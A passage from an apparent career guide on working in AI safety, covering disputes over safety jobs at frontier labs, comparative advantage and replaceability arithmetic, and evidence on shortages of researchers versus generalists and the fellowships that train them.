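Shrinking estimates on a logarithmic scale assumes that every role does at least some good, which people in AI safety disagree about. 80,000 Hours lists the risk of doing harm as the most important drawback of technical safety research, because some people in the field think other people's approaches increase the danger.

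People disagree most strongly about safety jobs at frontier companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which build the most capable AI models. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that key staff who were staying publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. So people who leave and people who stay can agree about the danger but disagree about whether the job helps.

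The following month, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He accepts there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with a company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also warns against motivated reasoning, which he says kept him from facing the risks of his own research for years. Bengio has a stake in this, since he runs LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safe AI that wants to recruit the people he is addressing.

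Joe Benton (2026) gives a more specific reason for leaving in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. He doubts that governments will find the will to slow AI down while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening inside them. He is moving to METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems, to help show that outside checks are possible.

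The fullest case for working inside is older than Bengio's letter. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explained why he was joining the company to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He thinks the technology has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future and that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He gives three main reasons for going anyway:

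- A frontier company can do useful things that others can't do as well, such as setting an example in testing for danger and sharing credible evidence of it. He guesses that at Anthropic this outweighs the harm from speeding up the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be.
- Even if a company does more harm than good, a particular job there can still do good.
- A pause is valuable largely because it buys time to learn how to make AI safe, so somebody has to be doing that work, and it would be reckless to rely on a pause lasting indefinitely.

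Carlsmith also admits that he is adding to a heavy concentration of safety talent at one company, that his colleagues may change his views, and that he has accepted shares that could lose value if the company puts safety first.

Alexander also argues that if no pause comes, the safety-minded companies could stop just short of superintelligence and spend whatever lead they have on alignment research. That would only work if they still had good alignment teams. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is functionally the same as the plan of people who openly want to dominate, who think they should get there first because they are the good guys.

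Yair Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argues that if a worried researcher turns down a job at a frontier company, someone equally able who doesn't care about existential risk will take it. If he is right, the researcher's skill makes no difference in either direction. Any good they do has to come from caring about different things, for instance by choosing research that might still work on superintelligent systems, or by influencing the company's decisions. His argument is strong for one person deciding alone but weaker against Bengio, who is asking many people to leave at once, because a company can't easily replace a whole field's worth of experienced staff.

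How much influence insiders have is therefore central, but the evidence on it is anecdotal. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni write that staff used to be free to disagree openly and consult outside experts, and that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also mention that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition about the pace of AI development. This is one side's account of a dispute, but it suggests that insiders can lose their influence quickly.

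The field may also overrate these jobs. Raymond Douglas (2026) argues in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* that money and status pull people towards cooperating with the companies more than is best. He has heard of people applying to safety fellowships mainly as a fast track into a frontier company. Kevin Frazier (2026) worries in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that the companies are also drawing away the academics whose expertise society needs to govern those companies.

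Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that a typical person in one of these jobs does 10 units of good a year and a 40% chance that they do 10 units of harm. The expected importance is 6 − 4 = 2. If the researcher becomes 70% confident that the job does good, its expected importance doubles to 4, which is the same gain as being twice as good at the job. At 50%, it falls to zero. Being better at the job also increases the harm in the bad case, where someone twice as good would do 20 units of harm a year. The researcher should find out what the particular team's work is used for, and what has happened to people there who objected, before spending more time working out how good they would be at the job.

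## When should comparative advantage change the choice?

People can multiply importance by fit to find where they would do the most good if nobody else changed their plans. But when several people are choosing among the same few jobs, the group sometimes achieves more if one of them takes a job that scores lower for them.

This can happen because personal fit measures only absolute advantage, which means being better at a task than others. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if their opportunity cost is lower, meaning that they give up less to do it. A reader of *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you’re best at*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an example from Greg Mankiw's economics textbook. The basketball player LeBron James can mow his lawn in two hours, but he could earn $30,000 in that time by filming an advert. His neighbour Kaitlyn would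 need four hours, in which she could earn $50 at McDonald's. LeBron has the absolute advantage in mowing because he is twice as fast, but Kaitlyn has the comparative advantage because she gives up only $50. If he pays her $100 to mow the lawn while he films the advert, she is $50 better off and he is $29,900 better off.

### One useful place in each role

80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* (2018) applies the idea to two invented people, Carlie and Dave, who can each go into research or outreach. The table gives the units of good each would do.

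| Person | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If outreach has room for both of them, they should both do it, for a total of 7 + 4 = 11, and each can choose without considering the other.

Now suppose each role has only one useful place, so a second person in it adds nothing. If Dave does research and Carlie does outreach, they do 1 + 7 = 8 units of good. If they swap, they do only 2 + 4 = 6. The best joint assignment, the allocation of people to roles that produces the most total value, therefore puts Dave in research, even though Carlie is better at research and Dave himself would do more good in outreach than in research. His fit is also worse in research, where he is half as productive as Carlie, than in outreach, where he is 57% as productive.

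This can hold even if the second outreach worker does some good. If Dave joined Carlie in outreach and did a quarter of his normal amount of good, he would add 1 unit, the same as in research. So he should switch to research only if crowding destroys more than three-quarters of the value of his outreach. One extra person rarely has that effect in a large field. 80,000 Hours suggests that comparative advantage may matter more in small groups for this reason, and the same should be true of specialised jobs with few posts.

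### Differences and ratios

80,000 Hours describes Dave as having a comparative advantage in research, but by the textbook definition Carlie has it. She would give up 7 units of outreach to do 2 of research, or 3.5 per unit, while Dave would give up 4 units of outreach to do 1 of research. By the textbook test, Carlie should therefore do research, but that is the worse assignment.

The textbook test works when people can divide their time. Suppose the group needed exactly 1 unit of research and had unlimited room for outreach. Carlie could supply the research in half her time, giving up 3.5 units of outreach, while Dave would need all of his time and give up 4, so Carlie should do it. But if the group has a single full-time research post that one person must fill, it should compare the net loss from moving each person. Moving Carlie out of outreach loses 7 − 2 = 5 units, and moving Dave loses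 4 − 1 = 3. Dave should move because the difference between his two figures is smaller, even though the ratio between them is larger.

Economists have studied this as the "assignment problem" since the 1950s. James Heckman's *Notes on "Assignment Problems and the Location of Economic Activities"* (2023) gives a similar example. A weaker worker would produce 1 at firm A or 9 at firm B, and a stronger worker would produce 2 or 11. The weaker worker has a comparative advantage at B, because 9/1 is more than 11/2. But if each firm has only one place, total output is higher with the weaker worker at A (1 + 11 = 12) than at B (9 + 2 = 11). If B had room for both, they would produce 20 there.

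Ratios do determine who should do which job if the two outputs multiply, which could happen if outreach is only as valuable as the research it publicises. Carlie should then do research, since 2 × 4 = 8 is more than 1 × 7 = 7. This doubles the research and cuts the outreach by less than half.

In an appendix, 80,000 Hours says that Dave should still do research when the outputs multiply. But there it gives him 3 units in outreach instead of 4, which changes the comparison to 7 against 6 in favour of him doing research. Changing one estimate by one unit therefore reverses the answer, and hardly anyone can estimate their own impact that precisely. When two assignments are this close, Carlie and Dave might as well choose the one they would enjoy more.

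### When other people's choices matter

Some roles are worth little without others, so people have reason to coordinate even if there is plenty of room in each role. 80,000 Hours gives an example with 60 people. Half are strong workers, who could each do 3 units of good directly or take an ordinary job and donate $4. The rest are weaker and could each do 1 unit or donate $2. Employing someone costs $2. If 20 of the strong workers donate, their $80 will employ the other 40 people, who do 60 units of good. If the 30 weaker workers donate instead, their $60 will employ all 30 strong ones, who do 90 units. The weaker workers should therefore be the donors, even though each gives half as much as a strong worker could.

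Coordination also matters more when people's skills don't match what the field needs. Suppose a field needs 50 researchers and 50 operations staff. If half of its 100 members are best suited to each, everyone can do what suits them. If 70 are best suited to research, about 20 of them should consider operations, ideally those who would lose the least by switching. AI safety probably has a mismatch like this, since so many newcomers hope to be researchers. 80,000 Hours now recommends that even people who would be a strong fit for other AI safety roles consider field-building, because most people with the right skills pursue research or policy.

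A group whose members all have the same skills may still need to coordinate. If Carlie and Dave would each produce 2 units in research and 7 in outreach, and there is one post in each, one of them should take the research post, though it doesn't matter which.

Ten people can fill ten posts in more than 3.6 million ways, too many to compare by hand. In an ordinary market, wages can solve this problem. Suppose employers care only about output and Carlie costs 2 units more to employ than Dave. The outreach employer gets 3 more units from Carlie than from Dave, so it hires her. The research employer would get only 1 more unit from her, so it hires Dave. They reach the best joint assignment without knowing anything about each other's work. Heckman shows that wages like these exist for any number of workers and firms.

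AI safety has no such market, because salaries there don't closely follow how much good people do. Carlie and Dave have to find out about each other in some other way and be willing to act on what they learn. Benjamin Todd and a colleague called Matt did this in the early days of 80,000 Hours, when both were deciding between running the organisation and earning money to donate. They judged that Todd would be better at running it and that Matt could earn more, so Todd became chief executive. This was an unusually easy case, because the two men knew each other and were comparing the same two jobs.

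### If Dave won't move

Suppose Dave is going to do outreach whatever happens. 80,000 Hours concludes that Carlie should do research, because she would add nothing as a second outreach worker and would do 2 units of good as a researcher. Together they then do 6 units instead of 8.

That is correct if Dave already holds the outreach post. If the post is still open, Carlie should apply for it. A sensible employer would choose her, and she would do 7 units where Dave would have done 4. That gain of 3 is more than the 2 she would add in research, even if Dave does nothing useful. If he takes the research post instead, the total is back to 8.

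Dave has to consider the risk that Carlie won't take the outreach post. Suppose she will leave the field if she doesn't. In research, Dave does 1 unit of good whatever she decides. In outreach, he adds 4 units if she leaves and nothing if she takes the post. So he should step aside for her only if he is more than 75% sure she will take it.

People who step aside for a better candidate usually know far less than that, and often only assume that such a candidate exists. The Forum post *Hiring? Avoid the Candidate Bystander Effect* describes hearing about once a week from someone who won't apply for a job because better people probably will. It speculates that the next-best person is often staying away for the same reason, and says this happens even with people who would probably get the job. This is an impression from conversations, but the arithmetic above suggests the mistake could be serious,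 because a missing application can leave a role empty for months, while an unnecessary one takes a few hours.

### Should applicants leave the comparison to employers?

A hiring manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports the effective altruism movement, thinks applicants mostly shouldn't try to work out their comparative advantage. In *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you’re best at*, the manager describes candidates who say they are the best in the world at optimising their company's obscure database. No effective altruism organisation needs that database, so they conclude that their comparative advantage is to stay where they are.

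They have forgotten to ask how much anyone needs the work. The world may need a 40th-percentile graphic designer in one organisation more than it needs the best database optimiser in another. The manager's broader objection is that only the employer can see who else is available, so candidates should apply and let the employer compare them. Two friends who are the only candidates for the same two jobs should think about comparative advantage, but the manager considers this rare and has found that the theory misleads people more often than it helps.

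The advice to apply is hard to fault. According to *Don't think, just apply! (usually)*, the first form often takes between 30 minutes and two hours, possibly less time than people spend agonising over whether to apply. The results are also informative. One software engineer told the hiring manager in a reply that their engineering applications had mostly failed, while their entries to writing contests had won small prizes. The engineer had always felt stronger at engineering, but effective altruism already has many engineers.

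Employers can't see everything either, though. They know who has applied to them but not what those people would do elsewhere. Suppose Priya would do 10 units of good in research and 9 as a programme manager, while Tom would do 8 and 2. Both employers are right to prefer Priya, given their own applicants. But if she accepts the job in which she would do more good, she goes into research and Tom becomes the programme manager, for a total of 12 units. If they swapped jobs, the total would be 17.

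Priya can avoid this by asking each employer how far ahead of its next choice she is. She is 2 units ahead of Tom in research and 7 ahead in programme management, so she should manage the programme. This comparison always agrees with the difference test when the same runner-up will take whichever job she doesn't take. The swap is better if 9 + 8 is more than 10 + 2, which is the same as 9 − 2 being more than 10 − 8.

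If the two jobs have different runners-up, she should take her lead over the runner-up for each job and add the good that person would do after losing the job to her. She then needs to know how large each lead is, whether the employer would hire the runner-up, and what the runner-up would do instead.

### The runner-up

Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* has the best figures on how far ahead the top candidate tends to be. On average, the leaders who answered valued their first choice at $88,737 more than their second for a junior post and $455,278 more for a senior one. Both gaps are about a third of the value they put on filling the post at all. So by their estimates, the runner-up would have provided about two-thirds of the value of the new hire.

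Employers rarely get to check estimates like these. Someone who hires people commented under *Some surprising hiring practices I follow* that they never learn how good the candidates they rejected were. The post's author replied that employers can follow rejected candidates who find work at similar organisations, which helps a little.

The winner of a crowded hiring round can still be hard to replace. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) describes simulations of applicant pools of different sizes. When ability followed a bell curve, the gap between the best two applicants shrank as more people applied and settled at about 0.3 standard deviations, but when ability was lognormal, the gap grew. A bigger pool contains more people who are nearly as good as the best, but is also more likely to contain someone exceptional. These effects cancelled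 out when the logarithm of ability had a standard deviation of about 0.4.

The simulations probably exaggerate the gap. People who would be terrible at a job don't apply, and people who are far too good for it apply for something more senior, so real applicants are more alike than the simulated ones. Employers also make mistakes, and the gaps shrank in a version of the simulation that allowed for this.

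The number of people an employer hires at once also matters. In the lognormal simulation, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was a twentieth of the gap between the top two. Someone who gets the last of ten fellowship places is therefore almost interchangeable with the person who just missed out. The strongest applicant in that group still adds a lot, because their place would otherwise have gone to the eleventh applicant.

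Taking a job does not always displace another candidate. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) examines how many jobs are created when one more person enters a line of work. The figure is close to zero when the number of places is fixed, as it roughly is for trainee barristers in Britain, and close to one when an employer hires everyone who meets its standard. Ben Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, gives the trading firm Jane Street as an example of such an employer.

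Most labour markets fall in between. An extra worker pushes pay down very slightly, so employers hire a few more people and some existing workers leave. If employers and workers respond equally strongly to the change in pay, the newcomer adds half a job. If workers respond twice as strongly as employers, the newcomer adds a third of a job. The article's guess for charities is between a half and one, because people who want charity work don't readily leave it when pay falls. These numbers come from theory, since economists have few good measurements for particular industries. In AI safety, a fellowship with 30 funded places is like the barristers' case, while a well-funded team that can't find enough qualified people is more like Jane Street.

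When the employer would otherwise hire the runner-up, what the runner-up does instead can matter more than the gap between the candidates. Dana, the invented project manager, adds 2.4 units of good a year as a programme manager if her runner-up does nothing useful instead. If the runner-up does 4 units in a post that would otherwise have stayed empty, Dana adds 6.4. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* argues that people in the same community should count this extra value. The runner-up might also displace a third person, who displaces a fourth, and so on until somebody fills an empty post or leaves the field.

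However, Dana might not value what the runner-up does next. *Replaceability with differing priorities* points out that someone who takes a job another suitable person would have filled may mostly be advancing the goals of the people they displace. If the runner-up goes to work on animal welfare, Dana's contribution to AI safety is still only 2.4 units.

Candidates can ask employers about most of this. Combining the questions that 80,000 Hours suggests with its earlier advice gives a list like this:

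- How much would I achieve in this role, and how much would your next-best candidate achieve?
- What would you do if you couldn't hire me?
- What would the other candidates do if they didn't get the job?
- How large a donation each year would be as useful to you as my work?

*Replaceability concerns and possible responses* suggests that asking an effective altruism organisation about the runner-up is unlikely to hurt an application, because these employers understand concerns about replaceability. Sometimes the answer makes the decision easy, for example if there is no runner-up.

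An employer that has just made an offer wants the candidate to accept, so it may overstate how much better they are than the runner-up. A plan to reopen the search or leave the post empty if they decline is better evidence than praise. The employer may also not know what the runner-up would do next, or may not feel free to discuss it. 80,000 Hours recommends starting with the job that best combines importance and fit, then adjusting for comparative advantage only as far as the evidence justifies. For most people the adjustment will be small, but a clear report that one employer has a strong runner-up and another has nobody could easily outweigh a modest difference in fit.

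### Talented friends

People who can't see the whole pool of candidates tend to compare themselves with the people they know. 80,000 Hours warns that someone whose friends are unusually good at a skill will easily conclude that it isn't their comparative advantage, even when the skill is rare in the wider community.

Suppose AI safety needs 50 programme managers and Dana would rank 30th among everyone who could do the job. If five of her closest friends rank in the top ten, she will be the worst manager of the six. The field still needs her, because it will have to hire at least 20 people who rank below her. If two of her friends become researchers instead, it will have to hire two more.

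Comparing oneself with the general public leads to the opposite mistake. 80,000 Hours often meets people who think they should do research instead of operations because they are analytical, but most people around them in effective altruism are analytical too. Someone with a high salary may also assume that they should keep earning and donate, without realising that some people already working directly on these problems could donate more than $500,000 a year.

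When allocating people to jobs, the right comparison is with everyone who could realistically fill the same posts. A common qualification can be valuable if few of those people have it. Greg Lewis, a doctor who had researched how much good doctors do, decided he could help more outside clinical medicine. Few researchers in effective altruism had medical degrees, which was one reason he thought he might have a comparative advantage in research on biological risks.

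The pool also changes over time. 80,000 Hours expects a growing community to become more like the general population, so a skill that is common among its early members but rare elsewhere may become scarcer within it. Someone who can start work next month should compare themselves with today's applicants, while someone about to begin five years of training needs to guess who will be applying when they finish.

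## Why do so many people aim for research, and is that a mistake?

Newcomers who compare themselves with others entering AI safety will mostly be comparing themselves with would-be researchers. In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation, which recruit and train people for the field, estimated in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* that more than 20 research fellowships (selective training programmes, usually a few months long) would train between 2,000 and 2,500 people that year. They expected about seven programmes for other kinds of work to train about 300.

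Those totals understate the gap for operations and programme management. The seven programmes train journalists, communicators, founders, people heading for American or European policy jobs, and organisers of university AI safety groups. None is mainly for operations staff or programme managers, and most of the university organisers still want to become researchers. Kairos and Constellation think the training open to field-builders leads to only 5 to 10 hires a year.

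These numbers are rough because the research total is a projection based partly on data from 2024 and earlier, and someone who does two fellowships in a year may be counted twice. 80,000 Hours estimated that the whole field had over a thousand people in 2025, which would mean that fellowships now train up to twice as many people in a year as the field employed. Kairos and Constellation think the field is larger, with a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other work. On their estimate, researchers outnumber everyone else by roughly ten to one, which is close to the ratio of seven or eight research fellows to every other fellow. The fellowships may just be reproducing the field's current mix of roles, so the imbalance is a mistake only if the field needs a different mix.

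The main evidence on whether too many people aim for research comes from hiring. Kairos and Constellation report that research openings attract dozens of qualified applicants. Other openings attract hundreds of applications, but often only 0 to 5 come from people who meet the core requirements of commitment to the mission, a good knowledge of AI safety and general competence. 80,000 Hours gives the example of IAPS, a think tank where thousands of people applied for one round of a policy fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run the fellowship.

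The "0 to 5" figure is an impression based on the two organisations' own hiring and on anecdotes about employers they don't name. It mostly concerns jobs that require a good knowledge of AI safety. For finance, legal and human resources work, which the two organisations call "hard ops", they think an experienced outsider is usually good enough.

Kairos and Constellation also used the same post to announce the Generator Residency, their new three-month programme for generalists, who manage programmes, people and projects and don't specialise in research. They presumably started it because of their experience of hiring, but promoting it gave them a reason to describe the shortage in strong terms.

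### What pulls people towards research

The route into research is easy to see, though few people complete it. A student can take an introductory course from the training organisation BlueDot, attend the ARENA technical bootcamp, do a supervised project through the SPAR programme, join MATS and then apply for junior research jobs. By contrast, a would-be generalist typically runs a university group and hopes that a field-building organisation will hire them. In *Concrete generalist projects in AI safety and how to do them*, people involved in the Generator Residency report that the field most often loses potential generalists after they have learned about AI safety but before they have enough to show for it to get into a fellowship.

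Fellowships may also change what people want. Kairos and Constellation have the impression that research fellowships often turn people who were open to several careers into researchers, and rarely do the reverse.

Status could matter too. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field gives researchers and prolific writers more credit than founders and field-builders, and that this drives potential founders away. He admits that he has less evidence than he would like and is a founder and field-builder himself. Others in the field think leadership already has the highest status.

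In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of posts on hiring in the field, Weronika Zurek (2026) makes a similar point about rewards. In most companies, the chief executive gets more money and prestige in return for more risk and responsibility. Zurek thinks the leader of an AI safety organisation often gets no more money or prestige than a technical researcher. This matters only to people who could do both jobs, but Zurek believes that many of the field's leaders are, or used to be, researchers.

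Pay probably has a smaller effect. 80,000 Hours says that the median technical job pays more than the median field-building job, but that many field-building organisations match private-sector pay for similar work. In 2026, Kairos advertised generalist posts at $105,000 to $145,000, and up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area. Jobs like these pay enough to live on, so financial need can't be the only reason people turn them down for research, though a computer science student may have even higher offers.

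Research fellowships also show employers that someone is committed. Suppose Dana, the invented project manager, applies for a senior management job in AI safety. Her rival joined MATS, became a researcher and later managed other researchers. Dana has far more management experience, but the rival has spent years visibly working on AI safety, so the employer may conclude that the rival cares more. Zurek notes that fellowships help people learn about the field and prove their commitment, but mostly select for research skill. So even someone who wants to work in operations has a reason to try for a research fellowship first.

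One experienced hiring manager doubts that commitment is the obstacle, because anyone who is committed can easily show it. The manager thinks MATS helps because employers know what it is and what doing well there looks like. Of four good hires with less familiar backgrounds, the manager thinks the organisation could easily have missed two or three if someone else had read their CVs. If this is right, Dana's problem is that nobody can tell how good her old job was.

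People also copy each other. Suppose nine of Dana's ten classmates in an introductory course apply for research fellowships. If two of them thought it through and the other seven followed, Dana has only two independent judgements that research is the best choice, although there appear to be nine. If she applies as well, the next student will see ten applications and be even more confident.

There is little direct evidence of how much copying happens. In *On revolutionary love in AI safety*, an organiser of the AI safety group at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes going from never having trained an AI model to getting into SPAR within six months. The organiser mostly credits senior members of the group, who offered encouragement, advice and contacts. This could be copying, but it could equally be good mentoring of someone well suited to research.

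All these influences would draw people towards research whether or not it was the best use of their time. That is a reason to distrust its popularity as evidence of its value, but it doesn't show that the people who choose research are wrong.

### Do researchers make good managers?

Because most fellowships select for research skill, some people who now run AI safety organisations or work on policy first entered the field as researchers. They may now be doing their second-best kind of work. The fellowships may also be turning away people who are not quite good enough at research but would be excellent at advocacy.

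The size of this loss depends on how strongly research ability and management ability are correlated. If the correlation is 0.3, people in the top 5% for research will on average be 0.6 standard deviations above the mean as managers, or at about the 73rd percentile, compared with two standard deviations for people in the top 5% for management. The 0.3 is only an illustration, since none of these sources measures the correlation in AI safety.

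The hiring manager who was sceptical about commitment would still choose the rival over someone like Dana on their CVs alone. A researcher can learn to be an adequate manager on the job, but an organisation can't teach a manager enough technical material to set research priorities well. A former civil servant who teaches university mathematics agrees, because an employer can give technical staff increasingly large leadership tasks but can't send a manager away for five years to study maths. The teacher once tried teaching maths to non-technical people at an effective altruism organisation, and they all dropped out.

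These are two people's experiences, but their case is plausible for jobs that involve judging research and much weaker for running events or hiring staff. People disagree even about research managers. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* draws on eight interviews and written answers that a team of aspiring generalists collected from senior staff at AI safety organisations in 2026. One participant thought a strong project manager would struggle to manage research without some background in it. Another thought that seniority mattered more and that a newcomer could pick up the context in weeks. A reader who has run a field-building organisation was sceptical of such claims and thought that picking up the context would take a lot of individual mentoring.

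The same interviews include examples of what can go wrong when researchers do other jobs. At one organisation, people without an operations background were running operations, and colleagues had to correct their work. At another, researchers had become managers out of a sense of duty and were learning to manage from courses and AI tools.

Giving up on research wouldn't necessarily have made it easier to get a fellowship. One count in August 2025 found only three full-time fellowships for non-researchers, none of which accepted more than 2% of applicants. Zurek found that many of the field's research fellowships accept fewer than 3%. Rates this low mean that places are scarce, but we can't tell from them how many applicants were good.

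The field still lacks senior researchers. MATS concluded from 23 interviews in late 2025 that organisations are extremely selective partly because they have too few senior people to supervise juniors. Kairos and Constellation think adding more researchers is becoming less valuable, especially for those outside the top 10%. Someone with a real chance of becoming a senior researcher therefore has a good reason to aim for research, however crowded the junior level is.

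### A shortage of applicants, training or jobs?

An employer who can't find a good generalist may be hiring at a time when too few people have the right skills, or when plenty of willing people would be suitable after a few months of training that nobody offers. Generalists who can't find work may be facing a shortage of jobs. More training would help if a lack of training is the problem, but if jobs are scarce, it would only make the competition worse.

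Emily Marais, a freelance web designer, spent six months trying to enter the field. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes how she redesigned web pages for two AI safety organisations without pay, took courses and went to conferences while keeping up her commercial work. Careers advisers told her that the field needed her skills, though she rarely saw roles on job boards that required them. By June she had some promising leads but no paid contract.

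A commenter on her post, who works in communications, reasoned that if organisations were desperate for generalists, people wouldn't have to work for months without pay to get a job. The commenter thought the field sounded more like publishing, which is famously competitive, and that people should at least say the field is short of *highly skilled* generalists.

Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, took up that suggestion and asked how to put it in a job advert. If he wrote "senior", he thought talented young people wouldn't apply. If he asked for "highly skilled" people, he would mostly be testing applicants' confidence. Asking trusted colleagues for names works, but it means he never hires from outside his own circle. His difficulty suggests that some suitable generalists exist but that they and employers can't recognise each other.

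According to the announcement for *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, a panel discussion in May 2026, people get hired mainly through referrals and familiarity with the field, and outsiders have no clear way in. Some outsiders do get in. Joping Chai, one of the panellists, manages people and operations at Apollo Research, a London AI safety organisation, and previously worked in consulting, online retail and Singapore's civil service. But many in the audience had just failed to get into the Generator Residency, and the UCLA organiser recalls their frustration at hearing that the field was short of people like them.

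The 2026 interviews suggest that there may be no shortage of motivated junior generalists, and that organisations instead lack senior people with experience in operations, management or dealing with institutions. One leader of a small research organisation saw no serious problem, having recently filled an operations gap through a referral. The interviewers approached about 20 organisations and heard mostly from those working on field-building and governance. They also admit that they expected to find a gap because they were trying to enter the field themselves.

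They offer four possible explanations of the pattern:

- Organisations across the field constantly lack generalists and can't reliably find them.
- Employers, candidates and funders each have a different problem, and these look like one problem from outside.
- Organisations run short only when someone leaves, then fill the gap through a referral.
- The shortage is concentrated in certain roles and at certain stages of an organisation's growth.

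The interviewers thought their evidence fitted the first three, but they had little evidence for the fourth. The other sources make the fourth look stronger. Zurek also found that experienced heads of operations and chiefs of staff were especially scarce, and that employers usually had to choose between committed juniors and experienced people who didn't share the mission. Grantmakers seem scarce too. Zurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants in AI safety, and reports that their teams lack the capacity to pursue every promising opportunity. Zurek found no solid evidence either way about founders, and almost no public information about what policy organisations need.

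Even estimates of how many applicants are qualified depend on who is counting and at what stage of hiring. One hiring manager routinely sees at least 20 applicants per round who look ready for the next stage. At another organisation, candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, which are short periods of real or realistic work. So "20 qualified applicants" and "0 to 5" could describe the same group before and after testing.

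These sources are also less independent than they look. Both 80,000 Hours and Zurek repeat Kairos and Constellation's estimate of the number of fellows, so their agreement doesn't corroborate it. Zurek had been around AI safety for only four months and warns that much of the review relies on a few people and organisations that publish a lot. The accounts from rejected applicants have the opposite bias, since people who found a job quickly have less reason to join a discussion about how hard it is to find one.

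The evidence supports the claim that some employers struggle to find experienced generalists who know the field, but not that AI safety is desperate for every capable non-researcher. Suppose a research post attracts 40 qualified applicants, and a programme manager's post attracts 300 applicants, of whom 3 are qualified. If employers choose at random among the qualified, a qualified researcher has a 1 in 40 chance and a qualified programme manager has a 1 in 3 chance. The 297 unqualified applicants have almost no chance. Someone deciding whether to leave research for programme management therefore needs to know whether they would be qualified.

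### What came of the Generator Residency

The residency was partly an attempt to move people from the 297 to the 3. It ran in Berkeley in the summer of 2026, with 27 residents. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes their projects. One resident was chief of staff to the founder of a new organisation and spent most of their time recruiting. Another interviewed more than ten AI safety managers, few of whom get any training when they start the role, and was testing a series of management workshops. A third was building a directory of promising applicants to replace the spreadsheets that organisations pass around.

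Kairos and Constellation hoped that most residents who wanted a job would be working full-time within 12 months of the programme ending. That deadline is August 2027, and the account of the projects gives no figures on jobs. Even a high employment rate would be hard to interpret, because a programme that picks the most capable applicants may be picking people who would have found work anyway.

A large share of the projects were about recruiting, training or placing other people. A commenter on the UCLA organiser's essay had heard people compare AI safety to a pyramid scheme, in which the easiest way to get paid is to persuade others to join. The commenter didn't think anyone was malicious, but worried that people running these programmes were losing touch with the research they train others to support. The comparison is too harsh for residents who worked directly for research or forecasting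 organisations, but fairer for a project whose graduates would mostly go on to run similar projects, because field-building does good only if enough of the people it brings in eventually do other work.

The field has responded quickly to the call for generalists. MATS has added a track for founders and field-builders, and SPAR now offers more than a dozen generalist projects. Gen Stream, a new programme in London, is for early-career generalists who need something before the Generator Residency, which runs once a year in the United States. Kairos received $50 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), grew from 3 staff to 12 in 2026, and was aiming for 18 by the end of the year. It also says many more people have started moving from research into generalist work.

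All this makes the April figures a poor guide for someone who would need two years of preparation. The new programmes will produce more generalists, and the new money will create more jobs for them, but nobody knows which number will grow faster. Competition for research training is also rising. SPAR received 6,000 applications for one round in 2026, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It expected to accept well over 500 people, or more than one in twelve.

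### Leaving research, and giving up on it too soon

Some people are glad they left research. Kidd almost didn't finish his doctorate in quantum physics, according to BlueDot Stories' *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, and later became co-executive director of MATS. He told the podcast Into AI Safety that when he joined MATS, as one of five participants in its pilot, he had never managed people professionally. But he had run a local effective altruism group for several years and held leadership roles in the scouts, so he had some evidence that he would be good at managing.

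Another former researcher, with a background in machine learning and physics, nearly turned down a job co-directing the Cambridge AI Safety Hub in 2024, but took it, planning to return to research after a year. They found that they enjoyed running an organisation more, and now think the move was at least ten times as good as the alternative. Stories like these show that a change can work out very well, but people whose change went badly are less likely to write about it. Nobody can observe what either person would have done as a researcher.

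80,000 Hours says moving from direct work, such as research or policy, into field-building is generally easier than the reverse. This makes starting in research less of a mistake for someone who is unsure, provided they reconsider later. Levin's 2022 argument for trying research had the same condition.

Automation is less decisive than people on either side suggest. Kairos and Constellation think AI may take over safety research sooner than most other work in the field, which is a reason to learn to manage people and projects. But if human researchers will be useful for only a few more years, someone already good at research has a reason to do as much of it as possible now.

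The opposite mistake is to avoid research because one's friends seem better at it. Suppose a fellowship accepts 3% of its applicants and always picks the best ones. Its median fellow is then better than 98.5% of applicants. Someone who is friends with the fellows could be better than 95% of applicants and still be the weakest researcher they know.

Real fellowships don't always pick the best applicants, so a rejection is also weak evidence. Zurek points out that reviewers with thousands of applications can spend very little time on each, that even the best assessment methods predict performance only moderately well, and that similar programmes can look for different things. A friend of the UCLA organiser spent more than two hours applying for the student group's introductory programme and lost all interest in AI safety when it turned him down. Several rejections from programmes with different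 criteria would have been better evidence, though even those could all be reactions to the same thin CV.

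## Is it better to build transferable skills or to aim for one path?

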